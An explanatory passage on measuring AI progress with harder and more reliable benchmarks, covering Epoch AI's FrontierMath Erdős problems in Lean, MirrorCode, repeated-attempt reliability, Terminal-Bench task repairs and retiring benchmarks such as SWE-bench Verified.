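To measure further progress, the makers need harder tasks. Epoch AI has added a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a $300 budget per attempt. Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four solved none.

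The same model scored 97.6% on one set of hard mathematics problems and 3% on a newer set. The newer set avoids two weaknesses of a conventional test, because nobody knew the answers in August 2026 and the grader checks the whole proof. But the 3% partly reflects the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean, where an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of code.

Benchmark designers can make some kinds of task harder without inventing a new test. In MirrorCode, they can choose larger programs for a system to rebuild. When Tom Adamczewski described the benchmark, models had not completed its hardest tasks, at around 100,000 lines of code. Greg Burnham, his colleague at Epoch AI, suggests releasing a few difficult tasks early to see whether models can already do them before spending months on a full benchmark.

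Benchmark makers can also keep the same tasks and measure reliability. Agents that succeed 99% and 95% of the time are four points apart on single attempts. If each task requires eight successes in a row, and attempts are independent, they score about 92% and 66%. In Epoch AI's extra attempts on the Erdős problems, which had larger budgets, Astra's reliability varied by problem, as it solved one in all six attempts and another in only one of three.

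Systems can also be compared by how much text they process and generate, but only if the tasks are sound. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that the makers changed, 28.8% of this text in failed attempts went on work that counts as solvable in version 2.1 but looked like wasted effort in the old version. Time limits also affect scores. Switching OpenAI's models from Codex to a simpler scaffold lowered their scores by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget for each task closed the gap.

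Retiring a benchmark is the best choice when its makers can't repair the grader or keep the answers away from new systems. OpenAI stopped recommending both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro after its audits. Makers of a retired benchmark should leave the tasks and results available, as Epoch AI does with the first version of Tier 4, so readers can still check earlier claims.
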